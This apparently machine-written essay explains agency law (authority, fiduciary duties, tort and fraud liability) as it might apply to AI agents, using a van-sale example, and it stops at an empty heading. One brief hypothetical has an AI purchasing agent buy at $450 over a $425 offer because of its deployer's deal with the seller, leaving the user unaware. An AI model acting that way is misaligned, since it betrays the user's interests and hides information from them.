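# What agency law says about AI agents' obligations to people other than their users

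## Principals, agents and third parties: the basic rules

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who keeps control over the work. Kleinberger (2011) points out in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* that this relationship arises almost wherever people or organisations work through somebody else: a broker who sells land for its owner is an agent, as are a bank teller and a manager who accepts a tenant for a landlord. Part of this law settles what principal and agent owe each other. The rest concerns third parties, meaning everyone else, such as a buyer who believed the broker, a customer whose details the teller can see, or a cyclist whom a delivery driver knocks down.

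The rules were developed for human beings and, later, companies. Whether they apply to software now matters because firms sell AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal over several steps and use tools such as a web browser. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots, which carry out the task. An AI agent that buys, sells or writes to strangers for its user affects the same people a human broker or clerk would. Calling these programs "agents" does not make them agents in the legal sense, and scholars dispute whether software can be one.

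American judges made most of agency law case by case. The usual reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) ("the Restatement"), in which practitioners, judges and academics summarise the rules courts have developed. It has no legal force of its own, but courts widely follow it, according to Westbrook's *From Fidelity to Precarity* (2024), though several states still prefer its 1958 predecessor on when an employee's act counts as part of the job. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), finds little variation between states and suggests that agency doctrine may differ less across common-law countries than other subjects do.

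### The three parties

Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", one in which the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The relationship arises when the principal shows a wish for someone to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's direction, and that person then agrees. Both can do this through words or conduct. Neither a contract nor payment is necessary.

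Whether an agency exists depends on how a reasonable person would interpret the parties' words and conduct, not on what they privately meant. Kleinberger gives the example of Henry II, who cried out for somebody to rid him of Thomas Becket and later protested that he had never wanted the archbishop dead. In Kleinberger's analysis, the four barons who killed Becket were still the king's agents because they could reasonably take the outburst as an instruction. Labels do not decide the matter either. Even if a franchise agreement says it creates no agency, a court will find one if the parties' actual dealings have the necessary elements.

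An agent is subject to the principal's control, unlike other people who look after someone else's interests. DeMott cites *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot initiative were not the state's agents when they defended the measure in court. The sponsors owed California no fiduciary duty and took no orders from it.

The definition in section 1.01 mentions only the principal and the agent. Third parties matter because principals mostly use agents to deal with the rest of the world; Kleinberger calls the agent the principal's "interface". That is also why Kleinberger thinks "Is X an agent of Y?" is usually a bad question unless it specifies a purpose. In *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers is a secret benefactor's agent for delivering money to Pip but not for receiving messages, so he refuses to carry Pip's thanks back.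 Commercial agents have similarly limited roles. A salesperson, for example, may have power to agree a price but not to lend the buyer the money.

### Actual and apparent authority

An agent's power to change the principal's legal position depends on authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Actual authority includes implied powers as well as express ones, because no principal can spell out every step.

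Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think this was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, consider a boss who sets a $100 limit. An assistant who then spends $150 has exceeded their authority and would have to cover the extra $50.

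An agent's implied authority extends only as far as the principal's purpose. In an exercise from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), Paul sends an agent to buy some first-edition gaming books. The agent may sign a purchase contract, but not one in which the seller, Paul's enemy from junior high, has slipped in a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration. The exercise adapts a 2018 case in which the court held that a tax and estate lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form had no authority to do so.

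Under section 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. An agent cannot create it just by claiming to have authority. *Apparent Agency*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, states that apparent authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

Westbrook discusses a 1917 case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, that shows how far the doctrine reaches. Edison's company had authorised an employee to engage a popular singer only on an unusual payment arrangement, but the employee gave the singer the more generous terms customary in the trade. Judge Learned Hand held the company to those terms. He reasoned that the point of delegating is to avoid "constant recourse by third persons to the principal", and that this benefit disappears if every outsider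 must check the agent's exact instructions. Because the company had put the employee in a job that normally carried certain powers, the singer could assume the employee had them.

An agent can disobey the principal and still bind the principal. According to DeMott, private restrictions on an agent have no effect against a third party if they contradict what the principal has shown that third party. But Section 8.09 still requires agents to stay within their actual authority, and an agent who exceeds it must make good the principal's loss. The third party keeps the bargain, while the principal bears the loss first and may try to recover it from the agent.

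### Loyalty to the principal, ordinary law for everyone else

An agent owes fiduciary duties to the principal, and Section 8.01 requires loyalty in everything connected with their relationship. Under the more specific duties that follow, an agent may not, without the principal's consent, take side benefits from third parties, act for the opposing side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. These rules do not require a seller's broker to be loyal to the buyer. Section 8.09 limits the agent's duty to obey to "lawful instructions", which matters to third parties because a principal cannot invoke that duty to make an agent break the law.

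Third parties' rights come mostly from contract and tort law. (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as negligence or fraud, for which the injured person can claim damages.) These rules bind agents because they bind everyone. A courier who drives carelessly breaches the duty that every driver owes to other road users, regardless of whom the courier is working for.

Agency law usually plays a supporting role in such disputes, one that Kleinberger calls auxiliary. Suppose Hadley sues Baxendale over an oral contract. Hadley admits that Baxendale never agreed to anything in person but says that one of Baxendale's clerks did. Contract law determines whether the clerk's words would have made a contract if Baxendale had spoken them, and agency law determines whether to treat them as Baxendale's. If Hadley cannot prove that the clerk said anything, the agency question doesn't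 matter. Tort cases are divided the same way, with separate rules on when a principal is liable for an agent's wrong.

Some agency rules protect third parties directly, and how they apply depends on what the third party knows. An agent who discloses the principal is, in the words of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, "not ordinarily party to the contract or liable for its breach". An agent who conceals the principal's identity or existence becomes a party too. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who does not know whom a buyer's agent represents cannot judge whether that person will pay, so the seller may hold the agent liable. The threat of liability also gives agents a reason to disclose whom they represent.

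### Why the law protects third parties at all

Desai and Riedl argue that agents are useful to principals only if the law also protects third parties. If the law favoured principals in every dispute, principals would keep the profitable contracts their agents signed and disown the rest. Third parties would learn that they couldn't rely on an agent's word and would stop dealing with agents. Principals could then do only as much business as they could handle in person.

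Courts reached similar results without relying on economics. Westbrook describes an 1883 Arkansas case in which the manager of a butcher's shop, without actual authority, agreed to sell hides and then ran off with the payment. Both the owner and the buyer were victims, but the court put the loss on the owner because the owner had presented the manager to the public as someone to trust.

Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), offers the fullest justification for holding principals responsible for their agents' acts. Dalley treats agency as a technology that extends what one person can do. Without special rules, the consequences of an agent's acts would mostly fall on the agent. Agency law returns them to the person who chose to use the agent. Because that person gets the benefits, they must also bear the losses that were reasonably foreseeable. The argument is partly economic, because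 people make better choices when they are liable for the harm their activities cause, and partly moral, because it is unfair to keep the gains from an activity and leave the losses to others.

Dalley anticipates the objection that when an agent makes a bad promise or injures someone, the principal's earlier decision to appoint the agent looks more like a background condition than a cause, because the agent's own act is much closer to the harm. Dalley replies that the appointment is an abnormal background condition because it puts the agent in dealings that the principal would otherwise have handled in person. The appointment also has legal effect only because the law gives it one, so the law can attach costs to it when granting that effect.

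Dalley's argument seems right for contracts but is more contentious for accidents. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued in 1881 that making one person pay for another's tort ran against the "instinct of justice". But bystanders need some argument like Dalley's to have a claim against the principal, because the argument from reliance covers only people who choose to deal with an agent. A pedestrian hit by a delivery driver, for example, has not relied on anyone.

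Even in contract, reliance on the principal does not explain every result. In the English case *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1893), the owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy certain goods. The manager bought them anyway, from a supplier who did not know the owners existed. The manager had no actual authority, and no apparent authority either, since the supplier could not have formed a belief about hidden owners. The court still made the owners pay. American courts followed the idea with mixed results, and the Restatement replaced it with a narrower rule for hidden principals. Dalley's principle fits the outcome fairly easily, because the owners took the profits of a business run by a manager, and a manager who orders supplies is a foreseeable part of that business.

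### Developer, deployer and user

It is usually clear who a human agent's principal is. An AI agent's principal can be harder to identify because up to three parties may be involved: the developer, who builds the model or system; the deployer, who offers it to others or runs it for some purpose; and the user, who gives it a task. One firm can be all three, as when a company builds its own purchasing software and uses it to buy its own supplies.

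The distinction between the user and the company that deploys the AI agent matters because their interests can diverge. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

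Much of the writing on AI agents concentrates on whether the software does what its user wants. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for leaving out agency law's protection of third parties in contract. That is a little harsh, since Kolt does ask who should be liable when harm occurs. Desai and Riedl make a similar complaint about computer science, whose standard theory of agents includes only a programmer and a program.

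Third parties can be in different positions. The other party to a deal can ask questions, bargain and refuse the deal. A person whose information the agent handles may have had no say in how the agent got it, or may have shared it in confidence. A bystander has agreed to nothing and may not know the agent exists until something goes wrong. One person can be in more than one of these positions at once.

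### The sale of Dana's van

Dana wants to sell a delivery van and uses an agent to do it. The facts are the same whether the agent is a human broker or an AI agent.

Dana asks $18,000 for the van but tells the agent that she will take $15,500. She tells the agent not to mention that the van was once in a collision. The agent also knows that the van's brakes are worn.

Omar, a prospective buyer, asks whether the van has been in any accidents. Lee, a rival bidder, tells the agent about an offer in confidence. To encourage a sale, the agent promises a warranty that Dana never approved. Then the brakes fail during a test drive, and the van injures a pedestrian.

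Omar is on the other side of a possible deal. So is Lee, who is also a person whose information the agent now holds. The pedestrian is a bystander. Their situations, and Dana's, raise these questions:

- What may the agent tell Omar about accidents, given Dana's instruction? Is refusing to answer different from answering no?
- Must the agent bring up the brakes if nobody asks about them?
- May the agent keep Dana's $15,500 figure from Omar?
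- May the agent pass Lee's offer on to Dana, or use it to push Omar's price up?
- Can Omar hold Dana to the warranty? If not, does the agent owe Omar anything for having promised it?
- Who pays for the pedestrian's injuries? If the agent is software, does the answer include the firm that deployed it or the firm that built it?

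## Legal doctrine on harm: when the agent pays and when the principal pays

The pedestrian hit by Dana's van can try to recover damages from both Dana and the agent who handled the sale. The two claims have separate requirements, so the pedestrian may win one and lose the other. Because a court cannot order a program to pay damages, the rules assume a human agent, and the agent here is a human broker.

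### The agent's own liability

Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, people who commit torts are liable for them even if they were acting as somebody's agent, with full authority and in the course of their job. Only a statute can change this. If a shop assistant carelessly drops a box on a customer's foot, the customer can sue both the assistant and the shop.

In *Mary Alice Keyes and Sean Leo Nadeau v. David Weller* (2024), the Texas Supreme Court held that agents who commit fraud can be personally liable even if they also own the company. Weller alleged that the two owners of an aircraft-parts business persuaded him to take a job by promising him 2% of its revenue in quarterly payments, and later told him that the company had never intended to pay quarterly. The owners relied on a Texas statute that protects shareholders from their company's contractual debts. Justice Lehrmann, writing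 for the court, explained that the statute limits what people owe as owners, whereas Weller was suing over what the two had said as the company's agents. The trial court still had to decide whether they had committed fraud.

Under Section 7.02, an agent who breaches a duty to the principal is liable to a third party only if the agent also breached a duty owed to that third party. If a broker forgets to deliver a client's bid, the broker has breached a duty to the client, but the seller who would have accepted the bid cannot sue the broker for the lost sale. Similarly, Lehrmann notes that an employee is personally liable for negligence only if the employee had a duty of care apart from the employer's. Drivers have such a duty, so an employee who causes a crash on the job is liable along with the employer.

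A duty is easiest to establish when the agent creates a physical risk, like the careless courier's duty to other road users. It is harder to hold an agent liable for failing to prevent a danger that somebody else created, because the law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. But an agent can take on a duty by agreeing to do a job that protects them. The usual authority is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the Kansas Court of Appeals quoted as Kansas law in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. It covers someone who undertakes services for another person and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on those services. If the provider does the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, the provider is liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed the third person, or if someone relied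 on the provider to do the job. A firm that agrees to inspect a building's lift and skips the inspection may therefore owe damages to an injured passenger, even though its contract was with the landlord.

Courts are reluctant to find such undertakings. Kansas courts require proof that the defendant took on an obligation through an affirmative act, and merely being involved in the work is not enough. In *Roe*, the court said that a state agency's statutory duty to investigate reports of child abuse was owed to the public at large. The agency could owe a particular person a duty in tort only if it took one on through an affirmative act or an agreement.

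Section 324A does not cover purely financial loss, which is all Weller claimed. Negligence law is much less generous with such losses, because one careless act can cost a long chain of people money even if they never dealt with the person responsible, and courts worry about liability without a clear limit. Justia's *Texas Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a suit by shareholders of a trust against the trust's advisers. The shareholders had alleged a real financial injury, but the court held that they could not sue individually because the advisory agreement created no duty to them. This limit has exceptions, including some for careless false statements, which fall under the law on truthfulness. By contrast, the law against deliberate wrongs such as fraud and theft directly protects people's money.

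An agent who commits a tort is liable to the victim even if the principal ordered it. Section 8.09 requires agents to obey only lawful instructions, so an agent who refuses such an order breaches no duty to the principal. An older Restatement rule that Lehrmann quotes also makes agents liable for knowingly helping with a principal's fraud, even if they tell no lies themselves. According to Saylor Academy, agents must normally repay what their torts cost the principal, but not if the principal directed them to commit the tort.

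### The principal's own fault

The principal who gave the order is liable too, because section 7.04 makes a principal liable for an agent's tort if the agent had actual authority for the conduct. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a short teaching text, gives the example of hiring someone to fight a third person. Section 7.04 also covers ratification, which means approving an act after it happens. A lender ratifies its debt collector's seizure of the wrong person's car if it learns of the mistake and keeps the car anyway.

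Section 7.04 can make a principal liable even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose a landowner sends a worker to cut down a tree that the landowner knows belongs to a neighbour, and the worker has no reason to doubt the instruction. The landowner is liable if it would have been a tort for the landowner to cut down the tree knowing whose it was, so a principal cannot escape liability by choosing an agent who knows less.

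Section 7.05 covers carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. H2O gives the example of someone who hires a pizza deliverer knowing that the deliverer always drives blindfolded. Most people who hire an agent know far less about the risk, and the dispute in their cases is about how much they should have found out.

A 2018 crash in Minnesota shows how difficult this can be. Alberto Lopez, nearing the end of an all-night shift hauling sugar beets, crossed the centre line and hit Pedro Alonzo's truck. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for impaired driving. His employer, Braaten Farms, had hired him without an application, an interview or a check of his driving record. Alonzo sued Menholt Farms, which had hired Braaten Farms as a contractor for many harvests and had never asked how it chose its drivers.

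In *Pedro Alonzo v. Richard Menholt* (Chutich, 2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court confirmed that people who hire contractors must take reasonable care in choosing them. How much care depends on how dangerous the work is and how much skill it takes. The hirer can usually rely on a contractor's good reputation for simple, low-risk work, but may have to investigate thoroughly for highly dangerous specialist work. For the hirer to be liable, the harm must also result from the quality that made the choice careless. If a contractor was a bad choice only because its equipment was poor, the hirer is liable for accidents caused by the equipment but not for those caused by the contractor's inattention.

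Alonzo still lost, because the justices divided evenly on whether a jury could find Menholt Farms careless, which left the lower court's decision against him in place. The trial judge had thought that asking a hirer to look into its contractor's own hiring went "one step too far". A judge on the court of appeals disagreed, reasoning that a jury could find that Braaten Farms was careless in hiring drivers and that Menholt Farms should have known it. The appeals judge's view seems better where the contractor's only job is to put drivers on public roads, since the contractor's safety then depends mostly on which drivers it chooses.

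The US Supreme Court removed an obstacle to similar claims in May 2026. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026), an injured driver had sued a freight broker for choosing a trucking company it knew had a subpar federal safety rating. The lower courts held that a federal statute on the trucking industry blocked the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the statute lets states regulate motor vehicle safety, and the duty to choose a trucking company carefully is part of that regulation.

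The duty to take care in choosing a contractor mostly protects outsiders. In *Suquilanda v. Skyway Roofing, Inc* (Georges, 2026), the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of a roofer who fell after unclipping his harness from a safety line that was too short. There was evidence that the general contractor knew the roofer's employer had received citations over fall protection on earlier jobs. The court still held that the general contractor owed the roofer no duty in choosing his employer. The general contractor's choice had not exposed him to a careless stranger, as it might have a passer-by, and workers' compensation already covered his injury.

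The roofer also argued that the general contractor had kept control of the work. A hirer who retains control over safety must exercise it carefully, but the court in Georges found that a right to give "general direction" was not enough to create this duty. Oddly, this gives hirers some reason to stay out of safety decisions altogether, and the duty to choose contractors carefully only partly makes up for it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies negligent selection and supervision to people who delegate tasks to AI agents, which concerns how losses are divided between users and firms.

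Under section 7.06, a principal who has a contractual or other legal duty to protect someone remains responsible for that duty after delegating the work, even if the principal chose the delegate carefully. The Fourth Circuit (2023) gives two examples from South Carolina. A landlord can be liable to tenants for a contractor's negligence, and a hospital can be liable for an independent contractor whom a patient reasonably mistook for staff.

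It is hard to predict which duties courts will treat this way. Chutich quotes a 1937 decision in which a Minnesota court called the general rule against liability for contractors "primarily important as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

### When an employer pays without being at fault

Section 7.07 makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee with great care. This rule, called respondeat superior, is the main form of vicarious liability, which is liability for somebody else's tort. The claimant has to prove that the person was an employee and committed the tort within that scope.

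For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. H2O's *Vicarious Liability* compares a store clerk with an electrician who comes in to fix the store's lights. The clerk is typically an employee because the owner sets the clerk's hours and tells the clerk how to do the job. The electrician, who sets their own hours and fees, brings their own tools and decides how to do the repair, is typically an independent contractor.

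The term "independent contractor" is confusing because some contractors are agents and others are not. Westbrook lists brokers and attorneys among those who are. They act for a principal and owe the principal loyalty, but the principal controls only the result, so section 7.07 does not apply to them. The Restatement's drafters tried to replace the term with "non-employee agent", without much success. The Restatement also defines "employee" differently from employment law. Under its definition, an unpaid helper can be an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the helper works.

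Section 7.07 puts an act within the scope of employment if the employee was doing assigned work or otherwise acting subject to the employer's control. The 1958 Restatement also required the act to occur substantially within authorised limits of time and space. Section 7.07 omits this requirement because many people now work away from the employer's premises and outside fixed hours.

An employee who does the job badly is still acting within the scope of employment. The Restatement's official comments, quoted by Horton (2024) in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC*, apply this rule to carelessness, mistakes and even disregard of the employer's instructions. If disregarding instructions took an employee outside that scope, an employer could avoid liability for its drivers' crashes by instructing them not to crash.

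Under section 7.07, employees leave the scope of employment when they begin acting independently and no longer intend to serve the employer at all, which can happen within seconds. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a junior restaurant manager handling an abusive customer's complaint slams a fist into a stack of trays, injuring the customer. The restaurant is liable because handling complaints was the manager's job. If the manager instead follows the customer into the car park and attacks them over a personal insult, the restaurant is not liable.

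The facts in *Vargas* fell between these. Two women at a McDonald's drive-through in Portland, Maine, disagreed with an employee over a cup of ice. A few minutes later, as he was walking back from delivering food to another car, one of them called out to him to have a good day. He answered with curses and a racial slur. The company that ran the restaurant did not dispute that this was unlawful discrimination, but Maine's highest court held that the company was not liable. Although the employee was at work and under the company's control, the court considered the slur too extreme to have served any purpose of the business.

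The court relied partly on the company's zero-tolerance policy, its training, the lack of earlier complaints about the employee and his prompt dismissal. The policy is relevant because an employee who knows the employer forbids racist abuse can hardly think it helps the business. The dismissal is weaker evidence because it came afterwards and reveals little about what the employee intended. This approach also risks turning a rule of liability without fault into an inquiry into whether the employer behaved well. Horton acknowledges that the older Restatement's list of factors may be more useful for accidents.

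English courts instead ask how closely the wrong was connected with the job. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), a petrol station attendant racially abused a customer, followed him to his car and beat him. The UK Supreme Court held the supermarket liable. The court warned in 2020 against reading that decision too broadly, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the American car-park illustration.

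Whether an employer is liable for an ordinary accident usually depends on what the employee was doing at the time. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, an employee drove negligently while travelling out of town for work. The Arizona Supreme Court asked whether he was furthering the employer's purposes and whether the employer had a right to control what he was doing, so an employer is not automatically liable for every drive an employee takes on a work trip.

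Section 7.08 also makes a principal vicariously liable when an agent, while dealing with a third party, uses apparent authority to commit a tort or conceal one, even if the agent is not an employee. In H2O's example, a seller tells customers that an agent will help with the sale of a bike. If the agent lies about what the bike is made of, the seller is liable for the fraud. The rule mainly covers false statements and similar wrongs, where the victim trusted the agent because of the position the principal had given the agent.

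### Who bears the loss in the end

Once the third party has been paid, the principal and agent may disagree about who should bear the cost. Westbrook counts indemnity, meaning reimbursement for costs and losses, among the few duties principals owe their agents. Under section 8.14, any contract between the two takes priority. Unless they agreed otherwise, the principal must cover payments the agent was authorised to make and losses the principal should fairly bear.

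An auctioneer who sells a painting for a client without knowing that the client stole it may still be liable to the true owner, because selling another person's property can be a tort even if the seller makes an honest mistake. The client gave the instruction and should reimburse the auctioneer.

Section 8.14 does not normally protect agents from the results of their own negligence or of acts they knew to be wrongful. In those cases, a principal who was liable only because of their relationship can usually seek repayment from the agent. That right may be of little use if the agent has no money. Saylor Academy points out that principals normally buy insurance against their agents' wrongs.

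A contract can change these results between the people who sign it. In *Suquilanda*, the subcontractor had promised to compensate the general contractor for losses arising from its work. Such a promise does not reduce what an injured outsider can claim.

### The pedestrian's claims

Suppose Omar was driving the van, and the broker knew the brakes were worn but handed him the keys without telling him.

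The claim against the broker is fairly strong. The broker created a physical risk by putting an unsafe van on a public road, and so owed a duty of care to the people nearby. A reasonable person would have had the brakes repaired or refused the test drive. The pedestrian must also prove that the worn brakes caused the accident, since Omar might have braked too late. If both contributed, the broker can still be liable, and the pedestrian may also have a claim against Omar.

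Acting for Dana's benefit does not excuse the broker from liability, and neither would an instruction from Dana to keep quiet about the brakes. The broker probably also had a duty to warn Dana about them. The pedestrian cannot sue for a breach of that duty, but the pedestrian's own claim does not depend on it.

The pedestrian's claim would be weaker if the broker had only advertised the van and Dana had handed over the keys, because the broker would have known about the danger but not created it. The pedestrian would probably have to show an undertaking under section 324A, for example that the broker had agreed to have the van inspected before anyone drove it and failed to do so.

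Dana's liability depends first on what she knew. If she knew about the brakes and allowed test drives anyway, she was negligent herself, and section 7.04 would make her liable even if the broker had known nothing. If she did not know, that section is less useful to the pedestrian, because the broker had authority to arrange a test drive but could hardly have believed that Dana wanted a buyer to drive a van with bad brakes. The pedestrian could argue that the law should treat the broker's knowledge as Dana's, which is called imputation, but it is uncertain how far a court would take this in an injury case.

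Section 7.05 would apply if Dana had chosen or supervised the broker carelessly. It would matter if she knew that the broker had let customers drive unsafe vehicles before. A reputation for overcharging would not matter, because overcharging did not cause the accident.

The result under section 7.06 depends on the state. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner could not delegate the duty to keep the brakes in working order. The owner was liable for a brake failure caused by a mechanic's negligence, although she had no reason to suspect a problem. Under that rule, the pedestrian could recover from Dana without proving that Dana was careless.

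Under section 7.07, Dana's liability depends on whether the broker is her employee and was doing her work. An independent broker who sells vehicles for many clients and decides how to show them is not her employee. If Dana instead runs a delivery business and told a member of her staff to sell the van, she is liable, because arranging test drives is part of that work. She would probably be liable even if she had forbidden test drives, since the employee was still trying to sell the van for her. She would probably not be liable if the employee had borrowed the van over the weekend to move a friend's furniture.

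Section 7.08 does not help, because the pedestrian never dealt with the broker and did not rely on any appearance of authority.

So if Dana was careful and did not know about the brake problem, and the broker was independent, the pedestrian may have no claim against her except in states with a rule like California's. The pedestrian could then claim only from the broker, who may be uninsured. If the broker was Dana's employee, the pedestrian can claim from Dana. If she pays $60,000, she may seek that sum from the employee, who has no right to indemnity for their own negligence. If Dana had known about the brake problem and the broker had not, the broker could ask her to cover the cost of defending the pedestrian's lawsuit.

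## Legal doctrine on truthfulness: false statements, silence and claims of authority

Unlike the pedestrian, Omar has not been injured by the van, but he may pay too much for it because of something the agent, still a human broker here, told him or kept from him. Negligence law is reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and careless false statements are the main exception.

### Fraud and careless statements

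A person commits fraud, which English courts call deceit, by making a false statement of fact, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intending someone else to act on it. The victim must also have relied on the statement and lost something as a result. American courts generally also require the fact to be material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision, and the reliance to be justifiable.

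Most disputes are about the speaker's state of mind. The leading case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a Plymouth tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. It needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took to be a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they had honestly believed what they wrote. A lack of reasonable grounds for a statement is evidence that the speaker did not believe it, but a court that accepts the belief as honest must reject the fraud claim.

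Most American states followed *Derry*, according to *Agency—Fraud—No Liability of Principal in Deceit for Innocent Misrepresentations of Agent*, a comment in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*. Others allowed a fraud claim against a speaker who was honest but careless. A few went further and in effect treated a confident assertion as a guarantee.

Elsewhere, a careless speaker may be liable for the separate tort of negligent misrepresentation. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight, and the buyer paid according to their certificate, which overstated it. New York's highest court made the weighers compensate the buyer because, although the seller had hired them, they knew the buyer would rely on their figure. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* now requires reasonable care from people who supply information to guide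 others in business, if they do so as part of their work or have a financial interest in the deal. A Canadian tribunal has applied the same tort to an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer.

A buyer who relied on a false statement about something important can usually rescind the deal, which means returning the goods and getting the money back, even if the speaker was careful and honest.

### When one person speaks and another knows the truth

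A principal and an agent often know different things. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, works through the possibilities with an example about a forged painting. Isabella, a collector, has Bernard sell the painting for her, and he tells the buyer, Junius, that it is a Vermeer.

If Bernard knows that the painting is a forgery and Isabella does not, both are liable for fraud. Bernard is liable because he told the lie, and Isabella because the law treats his knowledge as hers. She is liable even if she can prove that she authorised him to make only true statements. Junius can also rescind the sale against Isabella, but not against Bernard, who was never a party to it and does not have the money.

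Isabella would be liable even if Bernard had lied purely for his own gain. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith, & Co* (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held that the firm had to compensate her, although it had neither known about the fraud nor gained from it.

Bernard is in a similar position to Arvind Mehra, the managing director of a seller called Oakprime. A bank was due to pay Oakprime if the company produced documents showing that its goods had shipped by a certain date. The goods shipped late, and Mehra helped to obtain documents with a false date. The English Court of Appeal excused him, reasoning that the false statement was Oakprime's and not his. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), the House of Lords reversed that decision, because a person who lies on a company's behalf is still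 responsible for the lie. Mehra had also argued that the bank was partly to blame for its own loss, but the Law Gazette's *Banking law* reports that the court held a victim's carelessness to be no defence to fraud.

Suppose that Isabella knows about the forgery and keeps Bernard ignorant so that he will sell the work as genuine. She is liable for fraud. DeMott compares her to a seller who shows the buyer a catalogue that she knows is wrong. Bernard, like the catalogue's author, is innocent, and courts do not normally treat an agent as knowing what only the principal knows. An English court would not hold him liable for assisting her either. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court refused to hold two directors liable for their company's trade mark infringement because there was no finding that they knew about it. *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025)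 interprets the decision as establishing a general principle that nobody is liable for assisting a wrong they do not know about.

Bernard might also be honest but careless, for instance if he never opened a file that casts doubt on the painting. Junius could then claim damages from Isabella or rescind. In the United States, Junius might also have a claim against Bernard, whose commission gives him the kind of financial interest that section 552 covers. In England, Junius would often have no claim against Bernard because of *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods Ltd* (1998).

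David Williams and Christine Reid opened a health food shop in Rugby as franchisees of Natural Life, relying on its brochure and financial projections. The projections were careless and the shop failed. Natural Life also went out of business, so they sued its managing director, Richard Mistlin, and won at trial and in the Court of Appeal. Heatherington's *Personal liability for negligent misstatements*, written for franchisors, describes the case at that stage. The House of Lords then reversed the result, holding that a representative is liable for careless advice only if he has personally taken responsibility for it and the claimant has reasonably relied on that. Mistlin had barely dealt with the couple and had never suggested that he would personally answer for the figures. Lord Steyn's judgment, quoted in legalguide.ie's *Litigation & Crime*, applies the same test to anyone acting for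 a company or another person.

*Williams* and *Standard Chartered* are consistent because liability for careless advice, unlike liability for fraud, depends on having taken responsibility for the advice. A liar therefore cannot avoid liability by announcing that the lie is on somebody else's behalf. *Williams* also makes sense for junior staff, who would otherwise be guaranteeing their employer's work with their own savings. It is harder to defend when customers chose the firm because of one expert's reputation and the firm has no money left. Giliker complains in *Piercing the conceptual veil of voluntary assumption of responsibility* that "practical justice" gives lower-court judges little guidance in such cases.

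A person can be misled even though nobody has been dishonest. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), a man agreed to rent a furnished house after the owner's agent assured him that there was nothing objectionable about it. The owner knew there was a brothel next door, but the agent did not, and the owner had not told the agent to give that assurance. When the man refused to go through with the lease, the owner sued, and the court rejected the man's defence of fraud.

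More than a century later, the Court of Appeal confirmed that approach in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). A couple had paid £2,400 for a freshly decorated bungalow after an estate agent told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared. The owner, Strain, knew that the building had already subsided four times, but the agent did not. In an earlier article, the trial judge, Devlin, had distinguished owners who keep an agent ignorant on purpose from those who do so inadvertently. He put Strain, "with reservations", in the second group. The Court of Appeal agreed that there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty".

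A company may find it harder to use this argument. Lord Justice Singleton suggested that if one officer writes something untrue while many colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that the officer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true.

The *Washington University Law Quarterly* comment reports no American decision on the same facts, but it quotes the first Restatement of Agency (1933), under which a principal who should have known that the agent would make the false statement is liable as if the principal had made it negligently. This rule seems better than calling Strain a fraudster or leaving the buyers with the loss, because Strain could easily have told the agent about the subsidence. English law has since moved in the same direction. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller whose false statement led to a contract must pay damages unless the seller proves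 reasonable grounds for believing it, which Strain would have struggled to do.

### Imputation: treating the agent's knowledge as the principal's

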